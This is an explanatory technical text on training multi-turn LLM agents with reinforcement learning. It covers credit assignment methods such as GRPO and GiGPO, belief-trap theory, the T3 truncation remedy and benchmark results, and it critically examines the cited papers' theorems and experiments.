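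The longer each attempt is, the more attempts an agent needs to learn from. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. This is a rough scaling argument, not a measurement. Long attempts are common; for example, agents in one software-engineering setup that the survey cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one bad command at turn 3, GRPO also penalises the dozens of sensible actions that followed.

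A critic could in principle separate those actions, but using one does not always work better. In RAGEN's tests, PPO scored higher and stayed stable for longer than GRPO on Sokoban and on a choice between two gambles. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent slips sideways on two moves out of three. Wang and colleagues suggest that this randomness makes the expected reward hard to predict. On Sokoban and the gambles, both methods eventually collapsed into the repetitive reasoning called the echo trap.

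### When every attempt gets the same score

As with answers to a single question, a group of attempts with identical scores provides no learning signal. Whether all four fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

For a task with success rate p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same result is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. A player who guesses codes at random wins about 23% of games, so in about 35% of groups of four, all the attempts get the same result and the player learns nothing. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups, even with eight attempts each. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls these dead groups and removes them before each update. This stops them from diluting the batch but provides no new information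 about tasks the model always fails.

A group's advantages can also be non-zero when they carry no information about the task. RAGEN subtracts 0.1 from the reward when a model formats its response incorrectly. If four attempts fail and one of them also has a formatting error, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives three advantages of +0.58 and one of −1.73. The formatting error then has as much weight as the win did in the earlier example.

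### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, give separate credit to individual steps without training a critic. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that attempts from the same start often pass through the same state. It works as follows:

1. The program runs eight attempts at a task and computes an advantage for each whole attempt, much as GRPO does.
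2. It searches the attempts for states that occur more than once and collects the actions taken from each.
3. It gives each action a return, the final reward multiplied by γ for every step still to come, where γ is a discount of at most 1.
4. It subtracts the average return for that state, and in one version also divides by the standard deviation, to get a step advantage.
5. It adds the step advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt.

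The paper illustrates this with WebShop, a simulated online shop with over 1.1 million products. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. In another, it goes from the same results page to the next page and fails. If γ is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the return is 0.95 for the right click, 0.86 for the wrong click (three steps before the purchase) and 0 for moving to the next page. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives step advantages of about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it, but it ranks below the right one, whereas GRPO would have given both clicks the same advantage.

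These calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of about 363 seconds. Feng and colleagues found that removing either the step advantage or the whole-attempt advantage from GiGPO lowered success.

The table gives their success rates, in percent, beside those from a separate comparison in *SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both studies used Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on ALFWorld, the household simulator. WebShop also hides information, since the agent has to open product pages to read the details. The GiGPO results from Feng and colleagues are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

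| Task and model | Comparison by | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | Feng and colleagues | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | Zhang and colleagues | 80.5 | 68.0 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | Feng and colleagues | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | Zhang and colleagues | 71.1 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | Feng and colleagues | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | Zhang and colleagues | 49.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
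| WebShop, 7B | Feng and colleagues | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, 7B | Zhang and colleagues | 71.9 | 75.8 | 79.3 |

GiGPO ranks first in every row, and its lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is at least 12 points in both comparisons. The evidence from WebShop is weaker, with gains over GRPO of 10.6 and 9.1 points in Feng and colleagues' comparison but only 0.4 and 3.5 in *SELAUR*. The ranking of PPO and GRPO on ALFWorld reverses between the two comparisons at both model sizes, so neither result is strong evidence of which is better in general.

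*SELAUR* also proposes learning from failures by giving each failed attempt a reward based on how uncertain the model was about its own words, so that failures no longer all score the same. This raised the 1.5B model's success rate on WebShop from 67.6% with GiGPO to 76.6%, but the 7B model gained only 0.4 points. The reward may encourage a model to try alternatives, but it contains no information about which alternative is right.

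### Recognising a state that is hidden

GiGPO's comparison is fair only if the agent was in the same situation each time. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping steps whose observations are identical. When the state is hidden, an agent can have very different beliefs after identical observations. In the code game, the reply "one right, none misplaced" to a guess of 12 leaves 13, 14, 32 and 42 as possible codes. The same reply to a guess of 34 leaves 14, 24, 31 and 32. Guessing 13 next could win in the first case but not in the second, yet a program that matched only the latest reply would compare guesses made in the two cases as if they came from the same state.

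*Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes an ALFWorld agent, trained with GiGPO, that searched a countertop and a toilet for an object. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had already checked the countertop, but went back there anyway. An agent trained with the paper's own method tried a cabinet instead. This is a single example chosen to show a difference, so we can't use it to estimate how often GiGPO agents repeat a search. It does show a decision that depends on what the agent has already seen, which the current observation may leave out.

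A better comparison would match steps at which the agent held the same beliefs. In practice, researchers match histories, which contain the evidence for those beliefs. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO with those from groups that shared both the current state and the remembered history. Both methods' advantages differed from this standard, but GRPO's differed much more, so matching on the observation alone is better than not matching at all.

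Exact matches become rare, however, as more of the history has to agree. In ALFWorld, about 97% of steps had a match when only the current state had to agree, 54% when the two previous states did too, and 19% with four previous states. In WebShop, the shares were 90%, 40% and 9%. These numbers depend on the setup. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, with matching histories, 44.5% of ALFWorld steps and 33.7% of WebShop steps received no signal from the comparison.

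He and colleagues compromise by computing an advantage for each length of shared history and giving longer matches more weight. With a memory of two steps, this raised the 1.5B model's success on WebShop from GiGPO's 66.5% to 71.5%, and on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 84.8% to 90.2%. The 7B model gained less than one point on average. Extending GiGPO's memory to four steps raised the 1.5B model's success on WebShop to 73.2%. An agent also needs its history to choose actions, and in this case giving it more history helped more than refining the credit did.

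Hidden information also limits what can be learned about a single action from a record. Zhang proves this with an example where a hidden coin flip determines the action and the reward is always 1. The record would be the same whether the action helped or hurt compared with the alternative. Matching on observations alone causes a similar problem, because the agent's memory affects both its choice and its chance of success but is not matched. The credit for a step can then have the wrong sign.

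The effect on training is milder than this suggests. The group's average return acts as a baseline, and errors in a baseline cancel over many attempts if they do not depend on the action chosen, leaving mostly extra noise. Visiting the same state twice in one attempt can also cause some distortion, since the return from the second visit may depend on the action taken at the first.

Even recognising a repeated observation can be difficult outside simulators. *PGPO* (2026) notes that exact text matching works when an environment builds its replies from templates but becomes unreliable when the replies are random or paraphrased. *STAPO* (2026) uses text similarity for free-form observations, which risks grouping situations that differ in one important detail. If no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*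 (2026) adjusts the balance between step credit and whole-attempt credit for each decision, according to the probability the model assigned to its own response.

### Collecting useful attempts

The model can learn only from the attempts it makes, whatever the method of assigning credit. Wang and colleagues studied how to collect these attempts by training models on Sokoban and testing them on Sokoban, variants of it and Frozen Lake. The model sees the whole grid in these games, although Frozen Lake is unpredictable because the agent slips. The results are therefore evidence about training over many turns, but provide little evidence about finding hidden information.

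The first experiment varied the number of starting states while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Four attempts from each start worked best overall. On Frozen Lake, success was 21.5% with four attempts per start, 18.0% with 32, and 12.5% with one or two. On ordinary Sokoban, the results ranged only from 19.5% to 21.1%, a difference that chance alone could produce with 256 test puzzles. It is plausible that more varied starts help, but the evidence comes mostly from the other tests. GRPO also needs at least two attempts from each start because it compares them with each other.

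The second experiment varied how many actions the model could submit in one turn before seeing the result:

| Maximum actions per turn | Sokoban, % solved | Frozen Lake, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.11 | 11.72 |
| 2 | 16.41 | 18.36 |
| 3 | 19.53 | 20.88 |
| 4 | 26.95 | 20.70 |
| 5 | 28.13 | 21.09 |
| 6 | 33.59 | 18.36 |
| 7 | 22.27 | 19.53 |

Success on Sokoban peaked at six actions per turn. It rose at first partly because the standard setup limited each attempt to five turns, so a model limited to one action per turn could make only five moves. Sokoban is also predictable, and a player who can see the whole board loses little by planning six moves at once. On Frozen Lake, where a slip can spoil the rest of the plan, success hardly changed beyond two or three actions per turn.

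Longer batches have another drawback when the state is hidden. An agent that submits six actions together chooses the last five without seeing what the earlier ones revealed. In the code game, an agent that submitted all three guesses at once would make the second and third without feedback. The peak at six therefore doesn't indicate how many actions per batch would be best for a task that requires investigation.

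The third experiment compared collecting new attempts before every update with reusing one batch for five or ten updates. Collecting new attempts led to faster learning and better results on other tasks. The policy gradient assumes that the attempts came from the current policy. As the weights change, old attempts become less representative of what the model would do now, and PPO's clipping discards part of their signal.

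Learning from rewards was inefficient in these games even with good data collection. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate solutions from a search algorithm. That model solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, while the one trained by reinforcement learning solved 20.3%. On Frozen Lake the two were close, at 23% and 21.8% respectively.

### A test on real code

Software engineering is closer to practical work, and it hides information because an agent has to open files and run tests to find out what is wrong. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen and colleagues trained a 9B model on 8,622 software-repair tasks with a variant of GRPO that gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. On 77 other tasks, with eight attempts at each, the original model passed the hidden tests in 30.2% of valid runs. Reinforcement learning designed by the researchers raised this to 33.8%. Another version, in which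 an AI agent analysed each training run and proposed changes for people to approve, reached 38.2%. Giving every token in an attempt the same credit can therefore still improve results on long tasks, although the test set was small and each figure comes from a single random seed.

The best version added smaller rewards to the one for the final result. It gave 1 for passing the hidden tests, 0.1 for following instructions, 0.1 for searching the code before editing it and 0.15 for running tests after an edit. An earlier version gave 0.1 for each of the last two habits, so an attempt that only searched first scored the same as one that only ran tests afterwards. Many attempts tied, which removed much of the signal from comparing attempts within a group. Raising the reward for running tests to 0.15 broke those ties. Because the extra rewards directly reinforce looking before acting, the result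 doesn't show how much of that behaviour the model would have learned from the hidden tests alone.

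## Why do agents get stuck in costly blind trials?

Rewarding an agent for gathering information before it acts helps little if the agent keeps seeking information it already has. In one puzzle, a man watches the execution of someone who looks exactly like him, and the agent has to explain the scene by asking yes-or-no questions. The agent learns that the executed man was an identical twin, then asks about the twin again in different words. A more useful question would have been whether the man had framed his twin, which he had. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, use this example to introduce the belief-trap region, a set of beliefs from which the agent, on average, makes no further progress toward the truth. They argue that attempts caught in such a region waste turns and distort the credit given to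 earlier good questions.

### Distance from the truth

The theory measures how far a belief b is from the truth by the probability it gives to the true hidden state s*:

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*).

In the two-digit code game, the 12 codes start out equally likely, so Ψ is log 12 ≈ 2.48. It falls to log 4 ≈ 1.39 when four candidates are left, and to 0 when the agent is certain of the right code. The agent cannot compute Ψ, because that requires knowing the right code.

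The theory then compares the model with an ideal reasoner that starts from the same belief, receives the same reply and applies Bayes' rule. The update error c(b) is the average amount by which the model's new Ψ exceeds the ideal reasoner's.

Suppose the code is 42 and the first guess is 12, so that Bayes' rule leaves 13, 14, 32 and 42 equally likely. A model that almost overlooks the possibility that the 2 was the correct digit might assign 45% to each of 13 and 14, but only 5% to each of 32 and 42. Its Ψ is then −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00 instead of 1.39, an error of 1.61. That mistake alone does not trap the model. If it guesses 13 next, the reply is that neither digit is in the code. Only 42 fits, so a correct update would reduce Ψ to 0.

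A trap requires later updates to go wrong too. The central assumption is that they do, and that they get worse as the belief moves further from the truth:

c(b) ≥ m Ψ(b) − c₀ whenever Ψ(b) ≥ U₀,

with m greater than 0 and c₀ and U₀ at least 0. A model that is far off will therefore misread evidence by more than one that is nearly right.

### Why progress would stop

An agent's expected progress in one turn is the information that its action would provide to an ideal reasoner, minus the update error. Zou and colleagues show that, under two further assumptions, the first of these has an upper limit. The update error has none, since it grows with Ψ. At some distance from the truth the error must catch up, and from there on Ψ does not fall on average. The theorem puts this point at

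U = max{ U₀, (Ψ₁* + B + c₀) / m },

where Ψ₁* is the ideal reasoner's distance at the start and B is a constant that depends on how sensitive the agent's choices are to its beliefs and how informative the replies can be.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about errors. If mistakes grow without limit and information does not, progress must eventually stop. However, the theorem guarantees a trap only when the model's beliefs are far from the truth. With yes-or-no replies, B is at least 4. If m is 1 and c₀ is 0, the guaranteed trap begins only when the model gives the truth less than 2% of the probability it initially assigned, since e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. Agents may well get stuck sooner, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

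The proof also assumes that every possible reply has some minimum probability in every hidden state. In the code game, a reply of "one in the right place, none misplaced" is impossible for eight of the 12 codes. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover games in which a reply can rule out a candidate, including two of the paper's own tasks. The proof also does not show that an agent stays in the region once it enters, because a lucky reply can bring a particular attempt back below U even if the average does not fall.

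Zou and colleagues checked the assumption on a task called preference estimation. A simulated user rates films by a weighted sum of their attributes, and the agent has to work out the weights by asking which of two films the user prefers. It states its current estimate at every turn, so its belief is partly visible. They used the squared distance between the estimated and true weights in place of Ψ, and a standard approximate update in place of Bayes' rule. From more than 150,000 samples, they took the values near the bottom of the range of errors at each distance and fitted a line to them:

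| Model | Fitted lower limit on the error | Fitted where the distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 × distance − 3.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.466 × distance − 1.52 | 2 |

Both lines slope upward, as the assumption requires. But Zou and colleagues chose the starting distances by looking for where large errors appeared, which makes an upward slope more likely. The 7B model's line also stays below zero until the distance reaches about 31, so over much of the range it does not imply that the model updates worse than the approximate rule.

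### What a useless tail does to earlier credit

The second half of the argument concerns training. PPO, the method with a critic, usually assigns credit by generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots learning to walk. It adds up the critic's one-step estimates, written δₜ and now with the next prediction multiplied by a discount γ, and gives less weight to later ones:

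Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Lowering λ reduces noise but adds more error from the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value.

Suppose a good question raises the critic's prediction of success from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent then repeats itself for five turns, the prediction drops by 0.1 each time, and the attempt fails with a reward of 0. With γ = 1, the question's credit depends on λ as follows:

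| λ | Credit of the good question |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.20 |

The question was equally good in every row. At high λ, the later failure outweighs the immediate gain, so training on this attempt alone would make the agent less likely to ask the question.

Over many attempts this evens out. If the agent succeeds half the time after asking the question, the question's average credit at λ = 1 is +0.30, which equals the rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A problem arises when the agent nearly always loops afterwards, because the question then seldom leads to a reward.

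GRPO has the same problem. If four attempts open with the same good question, and one succeeds while three loop and fail, the question receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a net credit of zero. Any opening shared by all the attempts would get zero, so a fairer test adds four attempts that open with a poor question, one of which succeeds by luck. Both questions still get a net credit of zero because each leads to one success in four. Without the loops, all four attempts with the good question might have succeeded. The good question would then have received +3.10 in total and the poor one −3.10.

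The loops hide the difference between the two questions. The credit the questions receive is accurate in a sense, since a good question has little value to a model that cannot use the answer. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studies how training can be held back when a question's value depends on the model's ability to use the answer.

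### Can the credit turn negative?

Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a long enough tail can give early exploratory actions a negative credit on average, so that training pushes the wrong way. Their second theorem assumes that the critic's prediction rises with the belief in the truth, with a slope of at least κ. It also assumes that once the agent is trapped, its belief in the truth falls by at least ρ per step on average. The early action's credit is then sure to be negative if

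κρ > S_pre / S_tail,

where S_pre adds up the weights (γλ)ʲ for the steps before the trap, and S_tail does the same for the L steps in the tail. When γλ is close to 1, the condition becomes κρ > Δ/L, where Δ is the number of steps between the action and the trap. A longer tail makes the right-hand side smaller, which seems to make the condition easier to meet.

It can never hold, because the proof assumes that the critic's predictions lie between 0 and 1, and a belief is a probability, so it lies in the same range.

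1. A function that rises by at most 1 over an interval of length 1 cannot have a slope above 1 throughout, so κ ≤ 1.
2. A probability that falls by at least ρ on average in each of L steps loses at least Lρ in total. It cannot lose more than 1, so ρ ≤ 1/L.
3. Together these give κρ ≤ 1/L.
4. The first weight in S_pre is 1, and S_tail is a sum of L weights that are each at most 1, so S_pre / S_tail ≥ 1/L.

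This is a contradiction, because the left-hand side would have to be greater than 1/L but can never exceed 1/L. Lengthening the tail does not remove the contradiction, because a belief that falls for twice as long can fall only half as fast.

The assumption that the critic's predictions fall steadily has a further problem. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, a correct critic's predictions do not rise or fall on average, because any predictable fall would already be included in the earlier prediction. If the predictions keep falling while the agent is trapped, they were therefore too high when it entered the trap, and this error causes the distortion. Schulman and colleagues show that the critic's accuracy does not affect the average policy update when λ = 1, and Zou and colleagues trained with γ = λ = 1.

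The theorem's weaker inequality still holds, so if the critic loses confidence in this way, the tail reduces the credit of earlier actions. The formal argument does not show that the reduction is large enough to reverse the sign of that credit.

Zou and colleagues averaged the credit given to each of the first 500 tokens in failed attempts by a model trained with PPO. The averages were negative for preference estimation and for circuit decoding, in which the agent tests hidden logic circuits to identify them from a list. They were less negative when attempts ended at the first sign of a stall, and more negative when the turn limit rose from 6 to 15.

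Negative credit is expected here with or without a trap, because a failed attempt earned less than the critic predicted and the successful attempts that would balance it were left out. The effect of tail length is harder to explain. At γ = λ = 1, a failed attempt's early credit is minus the critic's prediction at that point, however long the tail. In circuit decoding the averages were between about −1.0 and −1.6, but minus a probability can't be lower than −1. Something else must have affected the calculation, perhaps a rescaling of credit across the batch or small penalties that add up over many tokens. The measurements show that cutting changes early credit in failed attempts, but not that ordinary training gives good questions negative credit overall.

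### Cutting an attempt once it stalls

The proposed remedy, T3 (for "truncating belief-trapped trajectories"), is simple and does not depend on the inversion theorem. It ends a training attempt when the agent has stopped making progress. Under the general rule, the program stops the attempt if the set of hypotheses that still fit the evidence has shrunk by no more than a small amount in each of the last k steps. It then trains on the part before the cut.

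In a game with a short list of candidates, the program can keep track of that set exactly. Other tasks need a substitute:

| Task | What the agent does | When T3 cuts the attempt | Maximum turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | Guesses a hidden number and learns how many digits are right or misplaced | The guess is not among the remaining candidates | 10 |
| Situation puzzles | Asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story | Five replies of "unknown" in a row | 15 |
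| Circuit decoding | Tests hidden circuits to identify them from a list | Three turns without eliminating a candidate | 10 |
| Preference estimation | Compares films to estimate a user's weights | The estimate moves away from the true weights twice in a row | 10 |
| Film recommendation | Does the same, then recommends a film it has not seen before | The same as for preference estimation | 5 |

In the last two tasks, the rule uses the true answer during training. The agent never sees the true weights, but the decision to cut an attempt depends on them, so training uses more information than the final reward. In the situation puzzles, the replies come from another language model that has the full story. The rules for number guessing and circuit decoding need only the replies and a program that encodes how the game works.

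Waiting longer before cutting reduces the risk of stopping an agent that was about to make progress, but it lets the useless tail grow. Zou and colleagues derive a safe waiting time for the case where every productive step makes at least some minimum progress and the program measures that progress with random noise. If the minimum progress exceeds the cutting threshold by one standard deviation of the noise, and the measurement has no systematic error, waiting six steps keeps the chance of a wrong cut below 5%. Real investigations do not guarantee progress at every step, so this is at best a rough guide.

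### When an informative guess looks like a mistake

Unlike the other rules, the number-guessing rule checks only whether a guess could have been the answer, not whether it was informative. This catches obvious blind trials, such as repeating a failed guess.

T3 also cuts off some attempts after a good guess. Suppose the reply to 12 is that one digit is misplaced and none is in the right place, which leaves 23, 24, 31 and 41 as possible codes. Guessing 34 would then leave two candidates whatever the reply: 24 and 31 if one digit is in the right place, or 23 and 41 if one is misplaced. T3 would still cut off the attempt, because 34 cannot be the code.

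The rule does no harm here because a better guess, 31, is among the candidates. It produces a different reply for each of the four codes. But the study's data include games where the best guess is outside the set. In one type of game, the number has four different digits from 1 to 5, and the first guess has three digits in the right place. If that guess was 1234, the candidates are 5234, 1534, 1254 and 1235. Guessing any one of them gives the same reply for all of the other three, so a player who follows the rule can only try them in turn. The guess 5124 cannot be right, but it gives a different reply for each candidate and so identifies the answer at once.

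| Strategy after the first guess | Average further guesses | Most further guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Try the candidates in turn | 2.5 | 4 |
| Guess 5124, then the answer | 2 | 2 |

T3 would therefore teach the model to avoid the faster strategy. The test scores would not show this, because the games allow ten turns and the reward does not depend on how many the agent uses. The difference could matter in an environment where each trial costs money or uses up a sample. The circuit-decoding rule avoids the problem by measuring whether the number of candidates decreases.

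### What the cuts achieved

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps separately with PPO, GRPO and group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of a whole response instead of each token. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the situation puzzles, where it gives the word overlap with the correct explanation on a scale of 0 to 100. Each pair of numbers shows the result without cutting, then with it.

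| Task | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 20.94 | 91.62 → 93.98 | 61.26 → 91.36 | 96.07 → 99.74 |
| Circuit decoding | 12.50 | 61.67 → 77.83 | 79.33 → 81.33 | 77.67 → 81.00 |
| Situation puzzles | 19.46 | 28.77 → 36.85 | 36.46 → 39.45 | 36.63 → 36.96 |
| Preference estimation | 23.67 | 42.00 → 49.00 | 51.67 → 52.33 | 59.00 → 62.00 |
| Film recommendation | 27.67 | 24.33 → 38.00 | 12.00 → 32.67 | 14.67 → 55.67 |

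Every score in the table rose, though some gains are tiny. With T3, GRPO solved two more of 300 test tasks in preference estimation and six more in circuit decoding. Its 30-point gain in number guessing is far too large to be an accident of the test set, but GRPO started from an unusually low score there. PPO and GSPO both passed 90% without T3, so T3 brought GRPO up to the level that PPO had already reached.

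In film recommendation, ordinary training made the model worse with all three algorithms, although Zou and colleagues write that all the trained agents substantially outperformed the untrained model. Ordinary GSPO reduced accuracy from 27.67% to 14.67%, while GSPO with cutting raised it to 55.67%. An ordinary reward reflects only whether the final recommendation was right, but the cuts in this task depend on the true weights, so they also respond to whether the estimate was improving along the way. Some of the 41-point gain may come from that extra information and not from removing useless turns.

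The two largest gains came from GRPO and GSPO, neither of which has a critic, so a critic's falling predictions cannot have caused them. For number guessing, a more direct explanation is that if a cut game counts as lost, the model can no longer contradict the evidence and still win by luck a few turns later. The cut in effect adds a rule that every guess must fit everything learned so far, and it ends the game at the guess that breaks this rule. This feedback is more precise than a loss after ten turns, and a model could learn from it even if early credit had never been distorted.

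Cutting also saved computation. With PPO on circuit decoding, training reached a reward of 0.65 using 66.4% of the tokens the ordinary version needed. With GSPO on number guessing, it reached 0.96 using 76.3% of the tokens. Rewards rose slightly more slowly per training step at first, but each step took less computation. Ordinary runs were also more likely to lose their gains later in training.

The improvement held when the tasks became harder than those used in training. For circuit decoding, Zou and colleagues trained a 14B model with ten candidate circuits and tested it with up to 30. With ten candidates, accuracy was 67.8% without cutting and 86.3% with it. With 30, both models did much worse, at 31.5% and 35.7%, and T3's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 4.2. For preference estimation, the gain ranged from 4.0 to 12.7 points in tests with 5 to 30 films available for comparison.

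### Which models benefit

Qwen2.5-3B gained little from T3, while the 7B and 14B versions gained clearly. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only slightly, but a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved the most of the models compared. Zou and colleagues suggest that models that track beliefs poorly fall into traps so quickly that little useful experience comes before the cut. In their theory, such models have a larger m, meaning their errors grow faster.

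Their other results do not support this explanation very well. The fitted slope was almost five times as large for the 32B model as for the 7B model, although the two lines cover different ranges. The share of attempts that met the cutting rule did not fall steadily with size either. In preference estimation with ten films, it was 42% for the 3B model, 51% for 7B, 23% for 14B and 38% for 32B. A model may simply have to make some good moves before training can reinforce them. Results under a stricter standard for success also suggest this. When preference estimation required a similarity of 0.95 to the true weights instead of 0.88, PPO succeeded only 4.33% of the time, and cutting did not help (3.67%).

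### Does it matter where the cut comes?

If T3 works by detecting traps, cutting at random should not work nearly as well. Zou and colleagues tested this with PPO by ending attempts at each step with a fixed probability. The results for circuit decoding were:

| When the program cuts an attempt | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Never | 61.67 |
| After 2 turns without progress | 69.17 |
| After 3 turns without progress | 77.83 |
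| After 4 turns without progress | 79.33 |
| At random, 10% chance per step | 69.00 |
| At random, 20% chance per step | 57.50 |
| At random, 50% chance per step | 13.17 |

Cutting attempts at random, with a 10% chance at each step, did as well as the rule with a two-turn wait. Part of the benefit therefore comes from shorter attempts, whether or not the agent was stuck. The rule gained roughly ten more points with longer waits, which is better evidence that detecting stuck agents helps. When the chance of a random cut was 50%, accuracy fell almost to the untrained model's 12.50%. An attempt then has about a 3% chance of getting past five steps, so few attempts last long enough to show where the model's questions lead. Cutting an attempt wrongly also removes credit that an early action deserved. When Zou and colleagues stopped successful attempts at the third turn, the average credit for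 those attempts' opening tokens fell.

In preference estimation, random cutting changed the score from 42.00% to between 39.00% and 44.67%, while the rule based on the true weights raised it to 49.00%. This also suggests that detecting where to cut matters, although the true weights are the answer to the task.

A version without access to the true weights cuts the attempt when the agent's estimate has barely moved for several turns. Zou and colleagues based the threshold for "barely" on the typical size of movements in earlier attempts. Three thresholds gave 44.33%, 50.67% and 49.00%, so this version can match the original rule. An estimate may also stop moving because it is already right, and the rule would cut that attempt too.

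They also tried updating the threshold during training. One setting reached 60.33%, the best PPO result on this task, but the settings on either side of it gave 44.33% and 43.67%. Because the peak is so narrow, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Both versions apply only to preference estimation, so it remains unclear how much of the gain in film recommendation would remain without the true weights.

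In the situation puzzles, another detector compares the wording of each question with earlier ones and cuts the attempt when two are too similar. With GRPO, this scored 39.44, practically the same as cutting after five replies of "unknown" (39.45). It would catch the repeated question about the twin, which the other rule would miss because the reply was "yes". With the strictest similarity setting, the program soon cut nearly every attempt, but the model still learned. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards, so cut attempts in this task must have been able to earn different rewards.

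### Getting out instead of stopping

T3 acts only during training, so it may make loops less common, but it gives the finished agent no way out of one. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on much newer models still get stuck. It uses "belief trapping" more broadly, for any stretch in which an agent keeps acting without meaningful progress toward its goal. On RCA-100, a set of tasks in diagnosing software service faults, its detector found trapping in 74% of Kimi-K3's attempts and 53% of GLM-5.3's. Kimi-K3 still had the higher accuracy, 51.5% against 49.5%, so an agent that gets stuck can still succeed, at least with help.

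The help comes from a system called PoS, which does not change the model's weights. At each step, the model updates a written record of what it believes about the world, what it still needs to find out and what it still needs to do. A second call to the same model checks the record for contradictions. The system then looks at the last few steps and calculates a health score,

H = 1 − P × max(S, R),

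where P is the share of open questions or unfinished goals that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurs. It calculates P separately for questions and goals and uses whichever gives the lower score. If all the open questions remain open and four of the last five steps achieved nothing, H is at most 0.2.

When H falls too low, PoS restricts the next action according to how the agent is stuck. An agent repeating a cycle must break it, one whose situation does not change must stop repeating the ineffective action, and one that has strayed from its current question must return to it. If the agent lacks information, its next action must also seek evidence that could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Cycles were the most common pattern in ALFWorld's household tasks. In 78% of the traps in ClinDiag, a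 set of medical diagnosis tasks, further investigation left the agent's beliefs unchanged.

PoS solved 88.8% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.7-Plus, and 73.1% when Luo and colleagues removed the detection and recovery steps. An agent that simply kept its full history solved 62.7%. On all four sets of tasks, a general instruction to recover worked less well than the specific restrictions. The written beliefs use many tokens, though. On RCA-100, the whole system used about five times as many tokens as the full-history agent. Removing detection and recovery reduced token use by only 9% and lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 34.0%.

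Models can get stuck even when no information is hidden. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* found a similar pattern in 89% of failures on a selected set of mathematics problems, where the model made an early error and its later checking never corrected it. The paper proposes cutting the reasoning just before the predicted error and restarting from there. But an agent that has used up its guesses or changed its environment may be unable to return to an earlier state, so it has to recover from its current one.

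## Why can rewards rise while the agent stops seeking information?

A model that diagnoses patients can score higher after training without getting better at questioning them. It may just guess better from the notes it starts with. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this problem. Information self-locking is a training state in which weak action selection and weak belief tracking each keep the other from improving. The model gets credit for a good question only if it uses the answer, and it can learn to use answers only if its questions bring informative ones.

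### Why guessing improves first

Suppose a medical agent gets the diagnosis right from the opening notes alone with probability g. It asks a useful question with probability q and makes proper use of the answer with probability u. If doing both always leads to the right diagnosis, its success rate is

J = g + (1 − g) × q × u.

Let g be 0.4, and let q and u both be 0.1. The agent then succeeds 40.6% of the time. Raising q to 0.2 increases this to only 41.2%, because the agent fails to use most of the answers. Raising g to 0.5 instead increases it to 50.5%. An algorithm that follows the reward will therefore mostly improve the guessing. As g rises, 1 − g shrinks, so asking questions adds even less to the success rate.

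If q and u were already 0.9, raising either by 0.1 would add 5.4 points, nine times as much as before. So the same reward can encourage a model to ask questions if it handles answers well, but barely affect its questioning if it doesn't.

### Measuring questions and answers separately

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on tasks that alternate between rounds where the model asks a question and rounds where it writes down its updated belief as a list of numbers. This lets the researchers measure how well the model asks questions separately from how well it updates its beliefs.

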